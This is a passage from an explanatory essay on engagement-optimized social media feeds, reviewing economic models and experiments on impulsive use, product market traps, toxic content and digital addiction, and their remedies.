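where *T* is the length of a session on the feed that would be best for the user. With *m* = 0.05, *d* = 0.02, *v*₀ = 1.5 and *T* = 5, the ceiling is 0.28, on a visit worth about 2.5. If moreishness can go up to 0.5, it rises to 1.72, and the guarantee is hardly worth having. The condition on value is demanding as well, because companies rank feeds on the assumption that some selections are worth a good deal more to a user than others.

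A company can use break reminders to gather evidence about whether its content is moreish, meaning that impulse keeps people consuming it. A reminder gives users who were staying only on impulse a chance to leave, while users who still want more will carry on. If many people leave right after a reminder, the content was probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it makes it easier to continue on impulse. If turning it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. The company can also ask users after a session how satisfied they are. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is likely to be both valuable and moreish.

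A company could also ask people how much time they had meant to spend. In the table, the user of the strong-pull feed wanted 5 items and went through 7.5. But the company should not aim for zero unwanted time, since a user who never opens the app has none either. In the example where value rises with moreishness, the user is best off with a feed on which one item in six is unwanted.

Each additional suggestion on the screen is also another chance to tempt the impulsive self. If each suggestion has an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, a screen with five has a 67 percent chance. Longer menus also give the deliberate self more to choose from, so some increase is good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a company testing for engagement tends to offer more choices than is best for the user, although they also construct a case where it offers too few.

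### What the model proves

Even a well-intentioned platform with unlimited records of session length can't always tell which feed serves users better, because two feeds can produce identical records and leave the user in very different positions. The theorems give the conditions under which this happens, and they show that longer sessions don't necessarily mean happier users. But the paper contains no measurements of any real feed, so it doesn't show whether TikTok or YouTube is closer to chips or to salad. That depends on how much of people's use is impulsive, which field experiments, discussed later, have tried to measure.

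Several of the model's assumptions give its company less information than a real one has. Facebook and YouTube can also use hidden posts, survey answers and return visits, and in the model return visits carry some information about how much a visit is worth. A company that tracked both session length and the number of visitors might notice that a change was driving some people away while keeping the rest on for longer.

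Other assumptions in the model make users safer than they may be in practice. The deliberate self correctly predicts whether a visit will do more harm than good on average, and the user never opens the app when it will. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed every evening lacks this protection, so their average gain can fall well below zero, and the company may never see the sudden drop in visits that would have warned it. The protection also fails when a user follows a friend's link and ends up in the feed without having decided to visit.

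Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit, which is central to Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, so earlier sessions do not change the user in their model. They acknowledge this and say that moreishness covers only part of what people mean by addiction. They also assume that items resemble independent draws from one pool and that the feed does not adapt to the user during a session.

### Users who try to train the feed

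A user in that model can only stay or leave. Many real users also try to train their feeds by skipping what they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a person must plan for this to be worthwhile. In Shirali's model, the deliberate self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm tries to maximize engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type after each acceptance or refusal.

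Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The singer's songs keep her listening for longer, so the algorithm plays them by default. Say a calm selection is worth 10 to her while she is working and the singer's songs are worth 8. If she accepts what she is offered, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but the algorithm learns what she is after and she gets 10 each time from then on. Refusing pays only if her planning horizon is longer than

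*r*(better) / (*r*(better) − *r*(tempting)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions

where *r* is the reward to her. Shirali defines the horizon as 1/(1 − γ), with γ the weight she gives to the next interaction compared with the present one. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 interactions ahead. The threshold is therefore highest when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one, since refusing it costs nearly as much and gains very little each time. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm has no reason to offer anything else.

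The threshold applies when people with other tastes have set the algorithm's default so firmly that a user can't shift it by refusing recommendations only now and then. If enough other users share her tastes, she can get the feed she wants without planning far ahead.

Shirali makes this easier by adding a signal that takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit, such as one extra click on a button to show disinterest. If the calm music holds the woman's attention for half as long as the singer's songs, and pressing the button takes effort worth 0.5, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to (10 − (8 × 0.5 − 0.5))/(10 − 8) = 3.25. She can now show what she wants by pressing the button while still listening to some of the singer's songs, instead of giving up the singer completely.

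X's "not interested" option is a signal of this kind. But Shirali's result assumes that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves and responds as well as possible, and that users know what each item is worth to them. The option also helps only the users who choose it. Still, the model weakens the inference by defenders of engagement that users want what they accept from the feed, because a user may accept an item only through not thinking five steps ahead.

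### More data and better predictions

Lerman places the impulsive self within a larger theory of what she calls functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between an algorithm's objective of predicting observable behavior and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. This mismatch can arise even when the algorithm works as designed. Lerman names three causes. First, she claims, as described earlier, that reflexive responses are easier to predict than considered ones. Second, what the algorithm shows people affects what they do, and their behavior becomes its training data. Third, these feedback loops run on millions of people at once. She attributes part of today's political hostility and teenage distress to this third cause, though she notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes the distress.

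Lerman gives a different reason for the outcome that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. In Lerman's account, the algorithm favors impulse because impulse is predictable. The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model doesn't need to predict impulse, because it can try different feeds and keep the ones that produce longer sessions. Both accounts could be right, but the two-selves model requires weaker assumptions.

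Her evidence is strongest on feedback. She cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them, a few songs became far more popular than the rest, and the winners varied widely between groups that started out identical. A song's quality, measured in a group without this influence, poorly predicted its success. The experiment shows how a ranking can separate popularity from quality, but not that impulse was responsible, since a person can deliberately try songs that others have chosen.

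Lerman concludes that neither more behavioral data nor more accurate predictions will close the gap, and the two-selves model supports her conclusion. With ten times as many session logs, the company in the table could estimate the 7.5 items more precisely but still wouldn't know which of the two feeds it was running. Perfect predictions of session length would only get it to the user's zero point sooner. She also argues that publishing the ranking criteria doesn't protect users, because people who know exactly how a feed works can still be drawn to it.

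Lerman then makes the stronger claim that adding terms to an engagement formula can't protect some values, such as stable preferences and diversity of viewpoints, and that protecting them requires limits on optimization itself. The two-selves model doesn't support this, because in that model a company that could measure moreishness could solve the problem by penalizing it in the formula. Her claim depends on the feedback loops, which the model leaves out.

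### Is the deliberate self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual preferences and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. Every finding of harm from moreishness depends on this choice. In the second stage of a visit, the user stays because the impulsive self likes what it sees, but the formula gives that enjoyment no value. Suppose each of the 2.5 extra items on the strong-pull feed gave the user pleasure worth 0.6. The extra items would then lower the visit's value by 1 instead of 2.5, leaving it at 1.5. If the pleasure were worth 1 or more per item, they wouldn't lower it at all. Whether to count this pleasure depends on what is good for people, which session data doesn't measure.

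When people choose inconsistently, many behavioral economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this procedure models a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given a psychological account of how such an agent would reason.

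In one field experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack such as a Mars bar than those who chose soon after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when people place an order seems a poor reason for them to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the right choice.

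Identifying the inner agent with System 2 doesn't help. Infante and colleagues point out that System 1 evolved first and must once have guided behavior by itself. System 2 came later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason why it should have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

They then imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give Joe the intelligence of Einstein, a perfect memory and the self-control of Gandhi, and change nothing else. He now knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. These facts may still not settle how much health the enjoyment is worth. If they don't, Joe makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently.

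The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that some cases are clear. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, fruit matters more to him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and isn't hungry. In the cafeteria he thinks that small pleasures matter too and that a person can be too strict about old resolutions. If he couldn't have afforded the cake, he might have regretted the fruit. Asking Joe which view reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

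The man who watches videos of kitchen accidents until half past midnight has the same problem. When he resolves on Sunday to go to bed earlier, he is rested and may have forgotten how badly he wants something mindless after a day at work. His Sunday view is more considered, which is a reason to take it seriously, but it still reflects his mood that day.

### How much of the argument survives

One answer to this objection does without an inner agent. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that uses only people's choices. The analyst first discards choices that clearly rest on a mistake, such as a vegetarian's refusal of a mince pie because she wrongly thinks it contains meat. One option then counts as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second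 when the first is available. If the remaining choices between two options change with the circumstances, the method doesn't rank them. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers the criticisms.

Applied to feeds, this method supports the complaint about clickbait, since a viewer who clicks on a misleading title is mistaken about what the video contains. It gives much less support to the complaint about impulse. The man knows what the kitchen clips are both when he picks them at midnight and when he rejects them on Sunday, so the method can't show which choice is better for him. Leaving that question open avoids paternalism, but it gives up most of what the two-selves model was supposed to show.

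Responding to Thoma, Sugden argues that people's sense of what matters to them may shift with momentary cues just as their choices do, so there may be no stable starting point from which to reason. He prefers to judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, whatever people do with them. On that view, a feed that lets people turn off autoplay is better than one that doesn't, and nobody needs to decide how often people should turn it off.

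People also disagree about whether we want help with our impulses. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, say that these make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) replies that this phrase can be read broadly enough to cover a wide range of cases, but then it no longer rules out paternalism, and that if it is read as describing what people actually want, it covers far fewer cases. Sunstein (2024) answers that whether people want to be nudged toward healthy lifestyles is an empirical question, and that evidence from numerous countries, including the United States, shows that they do. This is a fair reply to anyone who doubts that people want such help. But if the evidence consists of what people say when asked about their health, it shows what they want when they reflect on it, which is not necessarily what they want when they are choosing.

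The best reply to the objection starts from an exception that its proponents concede. Infante and colleagues accept that a two-system model may be a reasonable way to represent a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. Thoma and Sugden both treat failures of self-control as an exception, in which a person may really hold a preference while acting against it. *Taking the New Year’s Resolution Test seriously* defines such failures as cases where a person is aware of a temptation, tries to resist it and does not succeed. Policies against these failures need not be paternalistic, because they serve a goal that the person acknowledges. The person has already taken a side by trying to resist, so no outsider has to decide which self is the real one.

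For feeds, this covers the woman who sets a 30-minute limit and overrides it every night, or the man who deletes an app on Monday and reinstalls it on Wednesday. It doesn't cover everyone the two-selves model counts as harmed. In the second stage of a visit, the user in that model moves to the next item without considering whether to leave, and so isn't resisting the urge to stay. Someone who scrolls past midnight in a daze and doesn't much mind in the morning has not clearly failed at anything. The reply also needs a reliable way to tell when self-control has failed, and *Taking the New Year’s Resolution Test seriously* says economists have put surprisingly little work into finding one. Critics of feeds need to find out how many people try to cut down and can't.

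## The case that the trouble lies between people and in the market

Some people wish a feed didn't exist even though they have no trouble controlling their use of it. A student keeps Instagram because her classmates arrange parties and share news there. She rarely spends longer on it than she means to, but she would be happier if nobody at her university had it. She can only choose whether to keep her own account, and both her impulses and her considered view favor keeping it.

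Cases like hers lead some critics to look for the main problem in relations between users and in what advertisers pay for.

### Why the usual measure misses the problem

Suppose Maya and Leo are the only two people who might use an app. If both use it, they waste their evenings. But if only one does, that person enjoys knowing things the other doesn't, and the other feels left out.

| | Leo uses the app | Leo stays off |
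|---|---|---|
| **Maya uses the app** | Maya −2, Leo −2 | Maya 3, Leo −6 |
| **Maya stays off** | Maya −6, Leo 3 | Maya 0, Leo 0 |

Maya is better off using the app whether Leo uses it (−2 rather than −6) or not (3 rather than 0). Leo is in the same position, so both use it and end up at −2, although both would get 0 if neither used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody did.

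Economists usually measure what a free app is worth to its users by asking how much money they would need to give it up. Maya would fall from −2 to −6, so she asks for 4, and so does Leo. The usual measure therefore says that the app creates 8 units of value, when it has actually cost the two of them 4. In symbols, with *u* for Maya's well-being:

individual consumer surplus = *u*(she uses, he uses) − *u*(she stays off, he uses) = −2 − (−6) = 4

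product market surplus = *u*(she uses, he uses) − *u*(nobody uses) = −2 − 0 = −2

The two figures are equal if other people's use makes no difference to someone who stays off. Otherwise, the usual measure counts sparing Maya from being left out as a benefit of the app, although the app is the reason she would be left out. Experiments that pay a few people to give up Facebook for a month have the same weakness. They show how people fare when they leave and their friends stay, but not whether they are better off because Facebook exists.

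### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure both quantities in the summer of 2023 with students from 365 American universities. Their main samples included 371 students who used TikTok and 336 who didn't, along with 235 who used Instagram and 25 who didn't.

Each student first chose between keeping the account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money, while everyone else carried on as usual. The researchers raised or lowered the amount until they knew, to within $20, the lowest payment she would accept. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a selected student would receive it only if it exceeded her minimum. Overstating that minimum could therefore only make her miss an offer she would have liked.

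The researchers then described a larger study that would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university joined. In one version, they would offer every participant money to deactivate, and each user named the price she would accept under those conditions. In the other, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participants, including herself, deactivated or nothing changed. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss. They then offered students who preferred deactivation for everyone money to leave things as they were, and the amount these students turned down showed how much they wanted the platform gone.

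| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone for four weeks | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when the researchers ask the other participants to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves, including the user | would give up $24 | would give up $6 |
| Share choosing to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

By the formula above, being the only student off TikTok would cost the average user about $79 over four weeks, if we treat the campus as her whole social circle. Students who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more than users did. They would have given up an average of $65 to rid their campus of TikTok and $39 to rid it of Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

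Users would still need to be paid $39 to give up TikTok after the researchers had asked everyone else to leave. This suggests that a pact to quit together would be fragile, because each member would gain by going back, just as Maya gets 3 from being the only user.

Users also disagreed more than the averages suggest. The median Instagram user wanted the platform to stay and valued it at $10. Answers also changed when the researchers asked, hypothetically, whether users would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Only 33 percent of TikTok users preferred such a world, although 60 percent had chosen a month without TikTok on campus. Some people may want a month's break from TikTok without wanting to lose it for good. Among Instagram users, by contrast, 57 percent preferred a world without the platform.

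Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably value the platforms more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent preferred a world without Instagram. The campus-wide study never took place, because the researchers recruited fewer than two-thirds of the students on every campus. Participants in the Instagram survey had given it, on average, about a 45 percent chance of happening, so they seem to have seen it as a real but uncertain possibility.

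The researchers also put the same questions to 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps. These users valued the apps even when asked about everyone giving them up, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. This makes it unlikely that the method simply produces negative answers. But users also valued map apps less when asked about everyone leaving than about leaving alone, though the drop was smaller than for Instagram. Hardly anyone feels left out without a map app, so part of the drop probably has other causes, such as a dislike of large technology companies.

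The trap also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who stay away, because doing so can attract users. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) note that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. They suggest that ranking and notifications may also favor posts that people would hate to miss. The student experiment didn't test this, because the researchers asked about the existence of TikTok and Instagram, not about how they order posts. An Instagram with a purely chronological feed might be just as hard to leave.

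### Advertising pays for time

Feeds funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, whether or not they are glad they did. Suppose a user spends 50 minutes a day on a pleasant feed and would pay up to $10 a month for it. If the company adds posts that provoke her, she stays for 60 minutes but would pay only $8. A company funded by advertising then earns about 20 percent more, while one funded by subscriptions has to cut its price by 20 percent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) formalize this argument in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*. Harmful content can be profitable when it leads people to spend more time on the feed, so they warn against treating a rise in engagement as a rise in welfare.

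The argument depends on whether unpleasant posts keep people using a platform. In the toxic-content experiment mentioned earlier, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this on 742 people, most of whom they recruited through Twitter advertisements aimed at English-speaking Americans on desktop computers. The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a random 391 of them. A model scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1, and the extension hid everything above 0.3, roughly the point at which three in ten people would call a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The extension usually hid a post within half a second, and the next one moved up to fill the gap.

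It hid about 7 percent of what the three services offered and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7 percent. Time on Twitter didn't clearly change, but people opened it less often. Facebook users saw 2.3 fewer advertisements a day, a drop of 27 percent. An index combining all the measures of use fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations, and the result is only marginally significant under a more cautious statistical method. The evidence is strongest for Facebook.

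At Facebook's 2022 advertising prices, showing 2.3 fewer advertisements a day cost the company about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5 to $6 a year. That is a lot across a large user base, and the estimate covers only desktop use. Rivals may also gain from the change. Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social sites, which offset most of the time the three treated services lost.

Advertisers could make up the difference by paying more to appear beside pleasant posts, but there is little evidence that they do so for long. Many advertisers complained about safety after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, but it had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

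We can't tell from the drop in use whether people were better or worse off without the toxic posts, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts in a later task. People seemed to want more to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. "Toxic" therefore seems to cover both posts that people click on but dislike and posts that they enjoy.

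Other experiments complicate the idea that a healthier feed must lose money. In an experiment with 8 million people on a TikTok-like service in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts for some users. Their exposure to toxic content fell by 27 percent, but their use fell by 35 percent. A random feed also takes away other things people came for, so this result greatly overstates how much use would fall if only toxic content were removed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five gentler changes, such as raising constructive posts or adding reliable news, on 9,386 people for up to six months. Taken together, the changes cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X. At least one large company therefore seems to have been able to improve its feed without losing users' time. But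 the same people reported slightly worse experiences on social media overall, so the extra time on X is weak evidence that they preferred the new feed.

### What creators learn to make

Ranking also affects what people post. Suppose a cook posts recipes for a year to a few hundred viewers, then adds an insult about people who use garlic presses and reaches 50,000. The cook's next video will probably contain an insult too. Other cooks see what works, and those who don't copy it lose viewers to those who do. This can happen even if nobody, including the cook, prefers insults. Eventually even a user who switches to a chronological feed sees more insults, because the cooks she follows have started posting them.

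News outlets face the same pressure. *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a research review by Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), concludes that drawing readers from social media strengthens outlets' incentive to sensationalize stories.

Ordinary users also pass on the toxicity they see. When the browser extension hid toxic material, the average toxicity of what its users wrote fell by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. Rewards can't explain this, because the extension didn't change how many people saw these users' own posts. The users may have picked up a milder tone, or had fewer insults to answer.

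Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people miss most of the effect on creators, who still write for the users whose feeds haven't changed. Stray and colleagues expect a better ranking to have larger benefits if a platform adopts it for all users, because creators' incentives would change. This is plausible, but their experiment could not measure it, and creators may also learn to make posts that look constructive but are as manipulative as the old ones.

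### Trap or temptation?

The trap explains some things that the two-selves model can't. In that model, a person who struggles with impulse should welcome anything that keeps her off TikTok, whether or not her friends leave too. Yet 92 percent of TikTok users wanted to be paid if they were the only one leaving, and most then chose to have everyone leave without payment. People who don't use TikTok have no urge to resist, and in the two-selves model TikTok doesn't affect them, but most still wanted it gone. Concern for other people's self-control could also explain these answers, but fewer than 1 percent of students expressed it when they described how they would feel about leaving alone.

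Impulse explains other answers better than the trap does. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users to rank three outcomes: nobody leaves, everyone leaves, or only the user leaves. Leaving alone was the favorite of 33 percent of TikTok users and 29 percent of Instagram users. The trap doesn't keep these people from leaving, since they can delete the app today. The question was hypothetical, and far fewer were willing to deactivate without payment when the choice was real. But a person who repeatedly says she wants to quit and doesn't is the kind of user the two-selves model describes.

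The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it, and sorted the written answers into types, which could overlap. Fear of missing out came up in 76 percent of the answers about Instagram and 40 percent of those about TikTok. Addiction came up in 11 percent for Instagram and 33 percent for TikTok. The gap between leaving alone and everyone leaving is wider for TikTok, at $79 against $53 for Instagram. If fear of missing out caused the whole gap, it should be wider for Instagram, so something else also seems to be at work, at least on TikTok.

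Fear of missing out explains why someone keeps an account better than it explains why she is still watching strangers' videos at one in the morning. The same person can open the app because her friends are there and then keep watching because she can't stop.

### Remedies that follow from each view

The obvious remedies for impulsive use, such as time limits or the breaks and autoplay settings that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss, help one person at a time. They do little for the student who keeps Instagram for the parties, because a shorter visit means she misses more. She needs other people to change at the same time. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest rules against features that punish people for staying away, fewer notifications by default, and shared limits, such as hours when a whole campus stays offline. Some of them founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers to get groups of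 friends off social media together, so they have a stake in shared limits.

They also consider a tax on use. It would reduce the pressure on people who stay away, but also make the platform less useful to those who remain and like it. In their sample, a tax high enough to end all use would have raised average welfare. They don't recommend one, because many students did benefit and the sample provides little evidence about older adults.

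More competition might not help, because two smaller platforms could leave people afraid of missing out on both. Rules that let users of one service talk to users of another would weaken a dominant platform's hold, because leaving it would no longer cut people off from their friends. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models two platforms that compete partly through how much harmful but engaging content they show. In the model, campaigns to make people aware of such content can benefit all users but may also increase the dominant platform's market share.

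People who blame advertising would either change how companies earn money or monitor what they optimize. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), by one of the researchers behind the toxic-content experiment, proposes that regulators monitor the metrics that ranking systems maximize and check how well those metrics match users' long-term welfare.

### The same platform without advertising

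In the two-selves model the harm doesn't depend on advertising, so a public or charitable TikTok that kept ranking by viewing time would be no better. A monthly fee could help, because the deliberate self would decide whether to renew. The company could not charge for a feed that left users no better off, so it would have a reason to make visits more valuable instead of only making them longer.

If the advertising argument is right, the improvement should be larger, because harmful posts would reduce what people are willing to pay for a subscription. Time spent might still go up, since users would no longer have to give attention to advertisements to reach each post, an idea that Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) also explores in *Essays on Economics of Media*. The improvement also depends on users not caring how active everyone else is. In an appendix to their model, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán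 and Stalinski show that even a subscription service may include harmful posts if these make people more active and a busier service is worth more to everyone. This is most likely when the service has many users who are not very sensitive to its price.

If the trap is the main problem, subscriptions would not fix it. A student who wants $55 to quit TikTok for four weeks while other students stay on it would probably pay something to keep using it, even if she would also pay $24 to have the whole campus quit. Her subscription fee would show only that she prefers paying to being left out.

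## Do people use feeds more than they want to?

Defenders and critics of optimizing for engagement disagree about how much time people want to spend on feeds. If behavior shows what people want, someone who scrolls for two hours a day wants to scroll for two hours. In the two-selves model, she would have chosen to scroll less if asked in the morning.

Usage logs can't settle whether people use feeds more than they want to, but researchers can offer people a tool that locks them out of their apps and see who takes it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that did this with about 2,000 American adults and comes close to measuring overuse directly.

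### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

The researchers recruited people in the spring of 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded which app was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these six, a little under half of their total phone time.

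At the start of the study, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost everyone else said they used them too much. Those who reported overuse wanted to cut back by 34 percent on average. Their complaints were about particular apps. The average participant wanted to use Facebook 22 percent less but didn't want to change their use of email or maps. These are only stated preferences, so the researchers added two treatments in which people had to act, and gave each to a random share of participants.

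The first was a payment offered to a quarter of the participants, who could earn $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out to about $2.50 for each hour of use they gave up. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, so much of their scrolling was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had never had the offer, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less for a while had reduced their desire to use them later, which is what economists mean by habit.

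The researchers had announced the payment three weeks ahead. Under Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, people who plan around their habits would start cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. In the second half of the waiting period, participants used the apps only 2 minutes a day less, about 12 percent of the cut that fully forward-looking people would have made. Yet they understood the habit well enough to forecast, fairly accurately, how much the payment would change their use and that the change would last after the payment ended.

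In the second treatment, 60 percent of participants could set a daily limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so users had to decide in advance. When a user reached a limit, the app closed. Some users could reopen it immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend the limit at all. Users earned nothing for setting limits, but 89 percent set some that were tight enough to matter, and 78 percent still had them more than three weeks after the final survey.

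Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The limits would have cut use across all apps by 53 minutes a day, but people often gave themselves extensions. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. Participants were still willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three more weeks. Gruber and Köszegi had looked for this kind of evidence among smokers.

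A defender of engagement can answer that hardly anyone uses such tools on their own. When the study began, only 5 percent of the people surveyed had an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them from the experiment. Allcott and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that existing tools are too easy to evade, that people don't know about them, and that people don't much value the wasted time. Their surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect the feature would have had less effect without that help. So the experiment shows that many people accept help with their scrolling when it is offered, though far fewer seek it out.

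Participants also misjudged their future use, but only slightly. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. They made this error repeatedly, even though in each survey they had just seen their recent average and could earn money for an accurate guess. Most people who exceed their desired use seem to know roughly how far they will exceed it.

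### How 22 minutes becomes 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use of these apps. This estimate depends on a model, because the limits reduced average use by less than that. In the model, people's use in each three-week period increases with a stock of past use, much as in Becker and Murphy's theory. It also increases with temptation, an extra pull that people feel only when choosing and would not consider a reason to use the apps beforehand.

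The payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar per hour. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, as much as a payment of $1.09 an hour would. Temptation therefore acts like a subsidy of $1.09 an hour, and a tax of that size would bring use down to what people would choose in advance.

Habit then amplifies temptation. If *x* is use in one period and *S* is the stock of past use, the stock in the next period is

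*S*(next) = ρ(*S* + *x*)

and each unit of stock adds λ units of use. The way the payment's effect faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, gives a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15. An extra minute a day in one period thus leads to about a third of a minute a day in the next. Temptation raises use directly and also through the habit it builds. Once the habit has settled, the total is

24.3 / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

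which is 31 percent of 153 minutes. The dollar amounts cancel out, so the estimate depends on the effect of the limits and on a habit multiplier of nearly two.

This estimate assumes that the limits removed all of the temptation and nothing else. The researchers consider this cautious, since people could extend their limits, and most of their alternative assumptions produce higher estimates. The estimate could also be too high if people kept limits to please the researchers or because a survey had suggested it. But the limits were still cutting use by 19 minutes a day in the final week, six weeks after the last survey, so a wish to please the researchers seems unlikely to explain the effect.

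The multiplier is less certain, because it comes from only three numbers. If the last of them had been 10 minutes instead of 12, the same formula would give about 27 percent, and 14 minutes would give about 36 percent. The model also implies that limits should work better over time, as the old habit wears off, but their effect shrank. Allcott and colleagues point out this tension and suggest that people's motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. Without the multiplier, the estimate is 24.3 minutes out of 153, or 16 percent, which the experiment comes close to measuring directly. The larger figure is a projection that nobody has yet confirmed by keeping people on limits for a year.

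The estimate also depends on the assumption that what people choose a day ahead is what they really want. Infante and colleagues would object that a plan made the night before has no special authority over a choice made in the moment. Joe, their cafeteria customer, changes his mind when the display changes, but these participants were more consistent. They could loosen their limits on any day, whether they had just wasted an evening on Facebook or spent a dull one without it, and most kept limits in place for weeks. This makes their limits look more like a settled view than a passing mood, though it doesn't prove that an inner rational agent exists.

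In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) keep the estimate, rounding it to "about a third". They now put more weight on how much people differ, so they favor tools that people can choose for themselves over uniform rules. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

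They also caution that the experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, that its volunteers weren't typical Americans, and that short videos have since spread across most of the large services. Adjusting the sample to look more like the adult population raises the estimate. The participants were all adults, with an average age of 34, so the study provides little evidence about teenagers.

### Wanting money to leave and feeling better afterward

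Other experiments removed a service altogether. In a study published in 2020, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This cut their use by 60 minutes a day for 27 days and raised an index of their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. In a later study, around the 2020 US election, some people stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five weeks longer than others. A similar index rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 52nd percentile.

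These effects are small, but people's lives also changed only slightly. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 0.09 standard deviations is roughly 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy or group training. In their own experiment, paying people to cut down also raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, though that result weakens after a correction for testing several outcomes. The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement was in concentration and freedom from distraction, and neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

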